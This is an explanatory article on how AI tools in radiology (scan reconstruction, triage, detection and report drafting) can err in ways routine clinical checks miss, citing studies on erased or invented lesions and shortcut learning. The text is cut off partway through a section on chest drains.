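# Automated radiology: AI errors that routine clinical checks miss, and the oversight that could catch them

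## How a scan becomes a diagnosis, and what AI now does along the way

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from pictures of the inside of the body. The pictures come from X-rays, ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), mammography (X-rays of the breast) and computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections from X-rays taken at many angles. Radiologists, the doctors who read these images, often never meet the patient. They write a report, which another doctor uses to decide on treatment. Software has helped with parts of this work since the 1990s. In the past decade, neural networks trained on large collections of old scans have come into use at almost every step between the scanner and the treatment decision.

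These systems make mistakes, as radiologists do. Many are harmless, such as a box around a normal blood vessel, which a radiologist sees and ignores. The errors that matter most for safety are those a competent doctor would probably miss during the checks a scan normally gets. Following one scan is the easiest way to see where these errors can occur.

### One scan, from the scanner to the follow-up

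Suppose a woman of sixty comes to an emergency department with abdominal pain, and the doctor orders a CT. The scanner sends X-rays through her body from hundreds of angles and records how much gets through. A computer then has to reconstruct an image from these measurements, which are noisy, more so when the hospital keeps the radiation dose low. AI is already used at this step, before anyone sees the image. Neural networks suppress the noise, or make up for data that a quicker scan did not collect. Of the 86 AI devices that US regulators authorised between April and June 2026, Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, counted 23 that are built into scanners, sensors and other hardware, or into the platforms that acquire and reconstruct images.

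Her scan then joins a queue, which in emergency imaging is typically read in order of arrival. Triage software analyzes each new scan and moves it up the queue if it detects signs of an urgent condition. Aidoc (2026) obtained US clearance in January for one such product, which covers 14 acute conditions on abdominal CT. In the study behind that clearance, the software flagged, on average, 97% of patients who had one of the 11 newly added conditions and correctly left 98% of those without one unflagged. If triage software misses her condition, a radiologist still reads the scan, but later than if it had been flagged.

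The radiologist now scrolls through hundreds of slices, compares them with any earlier scans and keeps in mind why the doctor ordered the exam. Two types of software can help. Computer-aided detection marks areas for the radiologist to check. DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool, for instance, marks four categories of abnormality, and its European version analyses more than 2.8 million exams a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Computer-aided diagnosis also rates how suspicious a finding is. The mammography tool described in Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT MMG (v1.1.10)* lays a coloured heatmap over the breast image and scores the likelihood of cancer. Its maker intends radiologists to consult it after their own first read.

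After reading a scan, the radiologist produces a report that lists the findings and ends with an "impression", a short summary that may be the first or only part the treating doctor reads. Most radiologists dictate their reports, and some AI only tidies up what they dictate. *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, from Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of the largest US radiology practice, describes software that puts each spoken finding in its proper section and drafts the impression. Software for writing impressions is a small market of its own. Rad AI's *First Peer-Reviewed Study to Evaluate AI-Generated Impressions Demonstrates Radiologist Preference* (2026) describes a test on 200 cancer CT reports in which radiologists preferred the output of a specialised model to that of a general-purpose one. With all these tools, a radiologist has looked at the scan and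 put each finding into words before the AI works on the text. From here on, "draft report" means a report produced in the reverse order. The AI analyses the images and writes down what it found, and the radiologist starts from that text.

The radiologist edits the report and takes responsibility for it by signing it. If the woman's CT also caught the bottom of her lungs and shows a small nodule there, someone has to arrange another scan in a few months. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) reports that US doctors find more than 1.6 million lung nodules each year and that up to half never get the recommended follow-up. Qure.ai sells software that measures nodules and tracks the patients, so it has an interest in these figures. Follow-up also matters because the later scan, biopsy or operation is usually the only way to find out whether the original report was right.

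### Measuring whether the software is right

To score a tool, its makers compare its output with a reference standard, the best available evidence of what each patient had. For example, a breast ultrasound tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in July 2026 was tested against two kinds of reference standard (FDA, 2026). For whether a lump was cancer, the standard was a biopsy, or two years of follow-up in which the lump proved benign. For the lump's location and appearance, it was the opinion of two expert radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements. The second standard depends on expert judgment, so a tool that makes the same mistake as the experts is scored as correct.

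See-Mode, the tool's manufacturer, ran it on stored ultrasound images from 972 women, 45% of whom had cancer. The tool flagged 94.7% of the women with cancer (its sensitivity) and cleared 51.4% of the women without cancer (its specificity). Prevalence, the share of examined patients who have the condition, is far lower than 45% in a clinic, so See-Mode also recalculated the results for a prevalence of 10%. Here are the results per 1,000 women at each prevalence.

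| Per 1,000 women | Prevalence 45% (the study) | Prevalence 10% (closer to a clinic) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 426 | 95 |
| Cancers missed | 24 | 5 |
| Healthy women cleared | 283 | 463 |
| Healthy women flagged | 267 | 437 |
| Sensitivity | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| Share of flagged women who have cancer | 61% | 18% |
| Negative predictive value | 92% | 99% |

The bottom row matters most for any plan to let software clear patients alone. Negative predictive value is the share of exams called normal that really are normal. It rises from 92% to 99% here, although the tool has not changed. The 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because at 10% prevalence, calling every woman healthy without looking would be right 90% of the time. In a screening programme where one woman in 200 has cancer, the same policy would score 99.5% and miss every cancer. A high negative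 predictive value therefore means little without the prevalence and the sensitivity.

Sensitivity and specificity can also shift without any change to the model, because they depend on the operating point, the threshold at which its output changes from "normal" to "suspicious". The ultrasound tool grades lumps on a scale that American radiologists use, here from category 2 (benign) to 5 (very probably cancer). See-Mode set the threshold at 4A, the lowest suspicious grade. A threshold of 4B would have cleared more healthy women but missed more cancers.

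### From stored scans to live patients

See-Mode's numbers and its evidence on how doctors use the tool are both retrospective, meaning they come from stored scans of patients whose outcome was already known. Sixteen US radiologists read 589 of the cases twice, at least a month apart, once with the tool and once without. With the tool, their average sensitivity was 8 percentage points higher and their specificity was 4.4 points lower. See-Mode defends this trade-off by arguing that a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm, which seems reasonable for women who already have a lump.

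This is the normal way to test radiology AI. It is quick, it puts no patient at risk, and the correct diagnosis is already on record. But the makers choose the mix of cases (about half were cancers in the reader study), and the radiologists know that no patient depends on their decisions. The small number of cases is also a problem. Akshay Chaudhari, a co-founder of the developer Cognita Imaging, says that a few hundred cases may show that a model works in a narrow setting but will not show every way it can fail in practice.

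Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the tests that the FDA is considering for AI that generates text. In increasing order of strength, they run from tests on stored data, through "shadow deployment" (a silent trial in which the model processes live cases but clinicians do not see its output), to prospective and randomised studies, which follow patients forward from the moment doctors start using the tool. Few products have reached the prospective stage. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices cleared up to December 2025. The analysis linked 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, and only three had evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology made up 78% of the devices, and about 1% of radiology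 devices had a prospective trial. The search covered PubMed and trial registrations linked from FDA summaries, so it may have missed some studies, though surely too few to change the overall finding.

Meanwhile, the software has taken on more of the job, starting with detection. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) dates the earliest radiology entry on the FDA's list of AI devices to 1998, when ImageChecker was approved to mark suspicious spots on mammograms. Triage followed in 2018, when the FDA authorised Viz.ai's software for alerting specialists to a suspected stroke. Software that prepares a report for a doctor to approve had reached the US market by September 2024, when the FDA cleared See-Mode's thyroid ultrasound tool. The newest stage is autonomous reporting, in which AI issues a result on an exam that no radiologist reads. The German company Vara now holds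 a European certificate for it in breast screening.

The FDA's list held 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, 1,230 of them for radiology, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The number authorised each year grew from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. All but 61 of the 1,614 came through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. See-Mode, for example, compared its device with another company's breast ultrasound software, which the FDA had cleared in 2021. There is now a dispute over whether to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) clearance.

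These counts include a good deal of software that offers no diagnosis. Of the 211 devices the FDA added in July 2025, 58 were image-processing software, the most common category (Carey, *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*). The FDA warns that its list is incomplete. Authorisation also does not show that a device is used or beneficial, as GigHz (2026) notes of its founder's own peer-reviewed count of the list.

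### Which drafting products are on the market

Draft reports need more care than the other types, because trade coverage tends to run together products with very different legal standing.

US practices can buy the breast ultrasound tool in the table above, which is sold as DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound. The FDA's file lists it as SMART-B, the maker's name for it; Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that the two are the same product. The tool locates a single lump, describes features such as its shape and margin in a standard vocabulary, assigns a category, and produces a report that a physician must review and approve.

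a2z-Drafter has the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. a2z Radiology AI announced the certification on 12 November 2026, after review by Scarlet, one of the private bodies that the EU authorises to check medical devices. The software looks for 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, and the hospital's reporting system can turn the resulting list into draft text. DeepHealth will distribute it in Europe. a2z-Drafter has no FDA clearance and is not for sale in the United States, according to a footnote in the announcement (a2z Radiology AI, 2026). The company's three FDA-cleared triage tools for abdominal CT are separate products.

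Both of these drafting tools can report only what is on a fixed list. The products that have attracted more attention use vision-language models, which are neural networks that take in images and write free text. In the United States these products remain investigational. As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, according to Mesko, and was still asking the public how it should regulate such devices. Several companies do have a Breakthrough Device designation, which gives a developer priority access to FDA reviewers. Cognita's chest X-ray model got one in March 2026. Aidoc (2026) announced one in June for First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports; the designation covers four life-threatening findings. Harrison.ai received one in November for a system that also takes in earlier scans and the patient's history. Only 16% of Breakthrough devices have ever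 won permission to go on sale, according to Harrison.ai's own announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

Cognita's models are still investigational, but by 22 October 2026 they had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams and were adding more than 37,000 a day. All of this was done under a research protocol at Radiology Partners, the practice that owns Cognita, and the daily figure is about a quarter of the exams its network reads. These figures come from Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*, which also contains the best evidence so far for the technology. The company ran the models on 237,905 old exams and had radiologists judge a sample without knowing whether a finding came from the AI or from the original report. On X-rays of bones, joints and the abdomen,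 3.7% of the AI drafts had a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of the radiologists' reports. I take this as serious evidence that the drafts can match ordinary reporting.

The company also reports that the models raised detection by about 40% on average. That figure is harder to interpret because, for this count, the panels reviewed only cases where the draft or the original report had flagged something, so it leaves out any disease that both missed.

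Some report-drafting software sold in the US lets each practice choose the AI model that interprets the scans. HOPPR (2026) began selling one such product, Presto, in June. It takes findings from any vision-language model, including open-source and in-house ones, and inserts them into the radiologist's usual templates. How well the content of a draft has been tested therefore depends on the model the practice chose.

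### What the routine checks can catch

To catch errors, nearly all these products rely on the checks that a scan gets anyway. A radiologist looks at the images and signs the report, and sometimes a colleague reads the scan again. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and hospitals elsewhere often re-read a small sample for quality control. Together these checks make up routine clinical inspection, which works well against crude errors, such as a draft report that describes a fracture in a plainly intact bone.

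For routine clinical inspection to catch an AI error, four things have to go right, and the sections that follow show each of them failing:

- Someone looks at the scan. Autonomous reporting removes this step on purpose for the exams it covers.
- The evidence is visible in what they look at. If the reconstruction software has smoothed away a small tumour, the most careful radiologist in the world will be studying a picture without a tumour in it.
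- They notice the error and overrule the AI. A radiologist with a long queue and a fluent draft already on the screen has to spot what is wrong or absent, and then trust their own eyes over the text.
- The truth arrives in time for someone to link it to the error. See-Mode needed two years of follow-up to call a lump benign without a biopsy. A cancer that software missed may likewise surface years later, perhaps at another hospital, where nobody knows that an AI ever read the first scan.

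## Image reconstruction that looks better and shows less

A radiologist can only judge the picture on the screen, and in CT and MRI that picture is the result of a calculation. Let x be the true image, a long list of numbers giving the brightness of every point in a slice of the body. The scanner records a different list, y, and physics connects the two:

y = Ax + noise

A describes how the scanner turns anatomy into measurements. In CT, each number in y measures how much of an X-ray beam got through the body along one line. In MRI, each number is the strength of one spatial frequency, a pattern of stripes with a particular width and direction. Adding up all the patterns produces the image. Reconstruction means working backwards from y to x, which is called an inverse problem.

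A full-length scan collects enough measurements to determine the image x quite closely. A fast MRI scan skips many spatial frequencies (at fourfold acceleration it collects about a quarter of them), which leaves more unknowns than equations. A low-dose CT scan covers all the lines, but with fewer X-rays on each, so noise hides faint differences. In both cases, several different images fit the same measurements.

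Suppose a scan records only the sum of two neighbouring points, and the sum is 10. Uniform tissue with a brightness of 5 at both points would give that sum, and so would a small lesion with a brightness of 8 next to a point with a brightness of 2. The two images differ by +3 at one point and −3 at the other, and these differences cancel in the sum. Differences that A turns into zero make up the "null space" of A, and no software can recover them from y alone.

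The software still has to fill in the missing data. Conventional methods use crude rules, such as treating the skipped frequencies as zero, and the image becomes visibly blurred, streaky or noisy as more data are skipped. A neural network learns from thousands of other people's scans what a complete image usually looks like. If most of those scans had even tissue at those two points, the network outputs 5 and 5, and the patient with a lesion gets a sharp image of healthy tissue. The network may also add a lesion to a healthy patient's image if many of the scans had a bright spot there.

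Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They trained a network to sharpen blurred, noisy digits but left every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Given a blurred 4, it produced a crisp 9. Blurring that 9 gave the original input to within the noise, so in that sense the 9 was a legitimate answer.

Hospitals have good reasons to accept some of this risk. Shorter MRI scans reduce waiting lists and blurring from patients who move, and lower CT doses expose patients to less radiation. *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) cites a study of 7,346 exams in which one AI tool cut scanning time by up to 53%.

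### How a lesion disappears

The first warnings were about a more exotic failure, instability, in which a tiny change in the measurements can cause a large error in the image. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) reported that reconstruction networks are typically unstable. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) then explained these failures mathematically and argued that they are not rare, since purely random noise can cause them. Haller and colleagues are less worried, because the most dramatic examples relied on noise designed to fool the network, which a real scanner is extremely unlikely to produce, and because later studies found the networks fairly robust.

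A lesion can vanish even without unlucky noise. Iagaru and colleagues worked with brain scans from fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI data, at eightfold acceleration. They copied a detail from one patient's scan into another's and adjusted it so that it left almost no trace in the measurements. They used this method to add blood vessels to one brain, remove some from another and add a cyst to a third. The altered scans looked realistic, but the changes did not appear when a standard network reconstructed them. If a patient really had that cyst, it would be missing from the reconstruction. A larger mass did leave a trace in the measurements, so a reconstruction that falsely showed one would contradict the data.

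The mathematics in the same paper supports this pattern. Any method that fits its measurements and produces only a narrow range of answers will get some small details wrong. The size of those details depends on how much two realistic images can differ while producing the same measurements. This is a property of the scan, so collecting more data changes it but using a better network does not.

*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. All five researchers work at the FDA, but the views in the article are their own. They added a simulated lesion to a fastMRI brain image, undersampled the data fourfold and eightfold, and reconstructed each version with a conventional method and with a neural network. Both methods showed the lesion at fourfold undersampling, and both lost it at eightfold. The AI was therefore no worse than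 the conventional method at preserving the lesion. But at eightfold, the conventional image was so poor that a radiologist would have distrusted it, while the AI image still looked good enough for a diagnosis. The test used a single image with an artificial lesion, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

*Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases* (Jensen, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence from patients. Fifty-one people with colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver each had two CT scans within a single breath hold, one at the standard dose with conventional reconstruction and one with 65% less radiation and AI reconstruction. Three radiologists looked for 161 lesions averaging 0.7 cm in size. They found 159 on the standard images and 136 on the AI images, even though they rated the AI images as better.

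Jensen and colleagues identified a difference only among lesions of 0.5 cm or smaller. The radiologists found 63 of these 65 lesions on the standard images and 47 on the AI images. The totals imply that they also missed seven of the 96 larger lesions on the AI images and none on the standard images, so the difference may not be limited to the smallest lesions. The radiologists were less confident about individual lesions at the lower dose, which suggests that they noticed some of the loss. Radiology Business put the dose saving in its headline, *Deep learning decreases CT radiation dose by 65%*.

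This study changed both the reconstruction method and the dose, so it cannot show whether the AI or the lower dose was responsible. *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT* (Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, found that detection was worse at lower doses even without AI, which suggests that the dose was responsible. *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two causes by scanning 44 patients at three doses and reconstructing every scan with both a GE Healthcare AI product and the hospital's usual non-AI method. The results below are for the 233 lesions of 1 cm or smaller. A lesion counts as found if at least one of two radiologists marked it.

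| Radiation dose | Image noise, conventional | Image noise, AI | Small lesions found, conventional | Small lesions found, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.2 | 7.0 | 185 (79%) | 184 (79%) |
| 54% of standard | 13.5 | 8.1 | 130 (56%) | 128 (55%) |
| 36% of standard | 15.4 | 8.8 | 102 (44%) | 105 (45%) |

At every dose, the AI greatly reduced image noise but barely changed how many lesions the radiologists found. The lowest-dose AI images had less noise than the standard-dose conventional ones (8.8 against 11.2), yet radiologists found only 105 small lesions in them, compared with 185 in the conventional images. So the lower dose probably explains most of the loss that Jensen and colleagues saw. But by removing the noise, the AI removed a visible sign of how little data the radiologists had.

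A third radiologist used the standard-dose scans, together with earlier and later imaging, to decide which lesions were real, which may have biased the results in favor of the standard dose. This should not affect the comparison between AI and conventional images at the same dose.

### Findings that were never there

The opposite error is an invented finding. *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from Bern, in which a healthy 30-year-old man had an MRI for pain in his right hip. The hospital took one series of images conventionally, in 3 minutes 3 seconds, and another in 2 minutes 3 seconds with Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens product that reconstructs accelerated scans. The AI series showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a wider cartilage defect on the head of the femur, although the joint was intact in the conventional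 series.

Bosbach and colleagues treated the conventional series as correct and do not report that a surgeon looked inside the joint. The two series also differed in resolution and other settings, so the network may not be the only cause. Still, a radiologist with only the fast series could have reported cartilage damage in a man who probably had none.

A larger study of the same product, by Hakim and colleagues, suggests that smaller invented features are common. Iagaru and colleagues quote its findings that 94.5% of the accelerated brain sequences were of good or fair quality, but that 84.8% contained artifacts absent from the standard version. In two patients, new bright areas in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other sequences from the same exams showed no lesion there.

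Haller and colleagues expect radiologists to catch many invented findings, because these may look anatomically odd or appear on only one slice or one type of image. Checking neighbouring slices would not have helped in Bern, where the false defects ran through at least 11 consecutive images. Comparing different types of image worked for both the hip and the temporal lobes. But this requires the hospital to still acquire other images for comparison, and accelerated sequences usually replace the slower ones.

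### Which tests notice a lost lesion

Delfino and colleagues distinguish three ways to judge an image. Radiologists can rate its overall quality, usually from 1 to 5. A computer can calculate a score, such as the average difference from a reference image. In a task-based assessment, readers use the image for a specific job, such as finding metastases, and their answers are compared with a reference standard. *Deep learning and conventional hip MRI*, for example, used the findings from keyhole surgery in 32 patients as its reference standard. These methods can disagree, as they did in both examples above.

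| Type of test | Simulated brain lesion, AI at eightfold acceleration | Liver CT, low-dose AI compared with standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' rating | Looks diagnostic | Better (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5) |
| Numerical score | Smaller error than the fourfold conventional image, which still shows the lesion | Better (contrast-to-noise ratio 3.9 against 3.5) |
| Task-based assessment | Fails, because the lesion is missing | Worse (136 against 159 of 161 lesions found) |

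Only the task-based assessment detects the loss. The rating scale in *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026), a carefully blinded study, shows why ratings miss it. Images receive the top grade if they have sharp structures, little noise and no detectable artifacts, so an image from which the network has cleanly removed a tumour would also receive it.

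Numerical scores fail because they are averages. A common one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(peak² / MSE), where the peak is the highest possible brightness and MSE is the squared error averaged over every point in the image. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated that if a network erases a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about 6 mm across, the PSNR changes by roughly 0.03 decibels, which corresponds to a 0.7% change in the average error. Ordinary variation between scans is far greater. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (2025), a favourable study of a commercial tool, PSNR had a standard deviation of 4.6 decibels, about 150 times as much. Developers also often train their networks to maximise such scores, which does little to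 make the networks preserve small lesions.

Task-based tests are rarer because they need patients whose diagnosis is certain and readers with time to spare, and a result for liver metastases may not hold for strokes. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the FDA tried an easier method in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*. They trained a "model observer", a neural network that stands in for the human reader, and matched its performance to that of trained people. They inserted either a short line or two neighbouring dots into synthetic brain images, and the network had to classify which was present.

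With dots 4 mm apart and about fivefold acceleration, the observer scored about 25% lower on AI images than on fully sampled ones. With dots 5 mm apart, the drop was about 5%. The observer still scored slightly higher on AI images than on conventional images at the same acceleration. The AI images also had significantly higher PSNR than the conventional ones, but PSNR gave no sign that fine detail was missing.

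Few developers run tests of this type. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of AI reconstruction for brain MRI and found that none used a model observer. Only 18 recorded both a numerical score and a human reader's assessment of the same data. They reviewed how researchers test these methods and did not estimate how often a reconstruction in clinical use erases a lesion.

### The evidence on products in use

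Haller and colleagues asked manufacturers of commercial MRI tools for published studies and received 93. Of these, 94% assessed how good the images looked, while 29% clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions. Haller and colleagues conclude that hallucinations, meaning both invented and erased lesions, are probably rare at the twofold to fourfold acceleration typical of current products. This is plausible, since most of the dramatic failures occurred at much higher acceleration. But it is an expert judgment based on studies that mostly lacked a dedicated analysis of small lesions, and two of the seven authors have financial ties to companies in the field.

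Their own article describes a case in which probable tiny brain metastases, visible on a conventional scan, disappeared from a follow-up scan made with a commercial AI tool and reappeared on the next conventional scan. A doctor who saw only the middle scan might have concluded that treatment was working. The Bern hip scan also used a commercial product, at threefold acceleration, which is well within the range that Haller and colleagues consider safe.

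Regulatory clearance does little to fill this gap. Most scanners and reconstruction products reach the US market through 510(k) clearance with a very general indication, such as producing images of the whole body. Delfino and colleagues explain that manufacturers support such a claim with laboratory measurements and overall ratings of image quality, and that the FDA's guidance also asks for sample images. Manufacturers generally don't provide evidence on particular diagnostic tasks, though they can volunteer it for a specific task and have that use added to the label. The FDA regards a clinical study for every possible use as too burdensome, which is fair for a machine that doctors use for hundreds of purposes. But a hospital cannot infer from a general clearance that anyone has tested the product on small metastases.

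Much of the favourable research is also about how the images look. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* is one example. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* has a stronger design, because it reconstructed the same raw breast MRI data with and without AI, but its main outcomes were still the signal-to-noise ratio and how clearly structures seemed to stand out. UCLA Radiology (2025) describes its accelerated images as at least as clear as those from slower scans, and its director of MRI operations calls the technology a "win-win".

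Some studies do report better detection. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, AI reconstruction of the same scans helped one of two radiologists find significantly more metastases. Caruso and colleagues, cited by Njølstad and colleagues, reported that at standard dose radiologists found 32 of 33 very small liver lesions with AI and 26 without it. In a study of 47 patients, *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) found an advantage for a network that also sharpens the image, but they compared it with another AI method. These results are consistent with the mathematics because AI can make a faint lesion easier for a human to see by removing noise, even though it cannot add information about the patient.

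The case for using AI to collect less data is weaker. A prospective study covered in Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI-Powered Image Reconstruction Facilitate Lower Radiation Dosing with Dual-Energy CT* supports a dose reduction of up to 45% for liver metastases. But the low-dose scans also used dual-energy CT, which records X-rays at two energies, so the result may not be due to the AI. On present evidence, AI reconstruction of a full scan is harmless or mildly helpful for detection. A hospital risks missing small lesions when it relies on the AI to make up for a scan that is too fast or a dose that is too low.

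Changes too slight for a radiologist to see can also affect the software that analyzes the images next, which was usually trained on conventional images. One study that Haller and colleagues cite found that, in patients with multiple sclerosis, accelerated MRI raised the measured volume of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, by 4%. The whole brain normally shrinks by about 1% a year, so switching scanning methods between two visits could hide real loss.

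### Restoring the warning signs

The simplest safeguard is to label every image that AI has reconstructed or enhanced. Delfino and colleagues consider this information essential for reading a scan accurately, but radiologists do not always have it, because software built into the scanner may not show whether it has altered the image. If the label also gave the acceleration factor or dose, the radiologist would at least know how much the network had to fill in, but not where.

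Hospitals can also keep the images or raw data that an AI tool processes. Tools that work on finished images leave the original available for comparison, but those built into a scanner often give the user no access to their input data. With the raw data, someone could run a conventional reconstruction when a finding seems doubtful and see how poor the scan was. This would have immediately exposed the poor quality of the eightfold accelerated brain scan, but it would not have recovered the lesion, because the scanner never took the necessary measurements. When a small lesion would change the treatment, a slower MRI sequence or a standard CT dose is safer.

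Before buying, a hospital could ask for task-based test results on the lesions it most needs to find. Model observers make such tests cheaper, and *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) proposes a score tied to a specific detection task. The main obstacle is a lack of suitable data. None of the datasets named in the review by Mai and colleagues covers acute stroke or bleeding, two of the most serious conditions to miss on a brain scan.

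Uncertainty maps aim to show the radiologist where to be careful. The software generates many reconstructions that all fit the measurements, then highlights where they differ. In the earlier example, a good map would highlight both points, because 5 and 5 fits as well as 8 and 2. But the reconstructions usually all come from the same network. If it has learned that lesions never occur in a particular area, every reconstruction will show healthy tissue there and the map will show little uncertainty.

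Iagaru and colleagues suggest testing whether a scan could have detected a suspected lesion. An expert pastes the lesion into the image and calculates whether the measurements would have changed. If they would not, the scan cannot rule the lesion out, however clean the image looks. This method requires the expert to know what to look for. An automatic version searches a collection for pairs of different images that give nearly the same measurements, but it found no usable pairs among more than 16,500 brain slices.

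## Detection models that rely on the wrong features or fail in particular patients

Detection software can fail even when the scanner produces an accurate image. Most detection models are classifiers, neural networks that take in a scan and produce a score for each disease they cover. To train one, developers collect thousands of old scans, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The network scores a batch of scans, and a program compares the scores with the labels and slightly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. DenseNet-121, a popular design for chest X-rays, has about 7 million of these parameters. Developers don't specify what pneumonia looks like, so the network can learn to use anything in the image that helps predict the label, whether it is a cloudy patch of lung or a metal letter in the corner.

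A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. When a network has learned one, a pneumonia score of 0.9 looks the same on the screen whether the network based it on the lung or on a letter marked on the image. If the patient does have pneumonia, the score is also correct, even when it came from the letter.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

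In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only about 1% of the others. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and possible cases there were also labelled as pneumonia more liberally.

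The study measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

The network also did worse when tested on Mount Sinai alone (0.805) or the NIH alone (0.733) than on the two combined. Judging by the pneumonia rates, about 73% of the pairs of sick and healthy patients in the combined test match a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the images and scored each patient by the hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the combined test.

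A second network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Removing it would not have solved the problem, because on average 73% of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploit this by building training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%.

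| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new patients from the same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease, the network scored higher on images from its training hospitals and lower on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Performance does not always drop at a new hospital. The study found no significant difference in two of its five main comparisons.

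A model trained for a single hospital can still rely on the wrong features. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a neural network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could have used the make of scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

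COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Many developers trained them on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using positive images from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and negative images from the NIH. It lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

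They then edited the images to find out why. Swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided those for the positive image by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Simpler networks and stricter labels did not close the gap between hospitals, which makes shortcuts the most likely explanation.

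However, testing at a new hospital will not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, in images from hospitals they had not been trained on. If those features correlate with the disease at both the training hospital and the new one, a model can rely on them and still pass the test.

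Better data helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect specific shortcuts. They found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, the networks can find only the types of shortcut they were designed to detect.

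### Chest drains and the patients who still need a diagnosis

Some shortcuts come from medical treatment, so they exist in every hospital. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Follow-up X-rays of treated patients then enter the training data labeled "pneumothorax".

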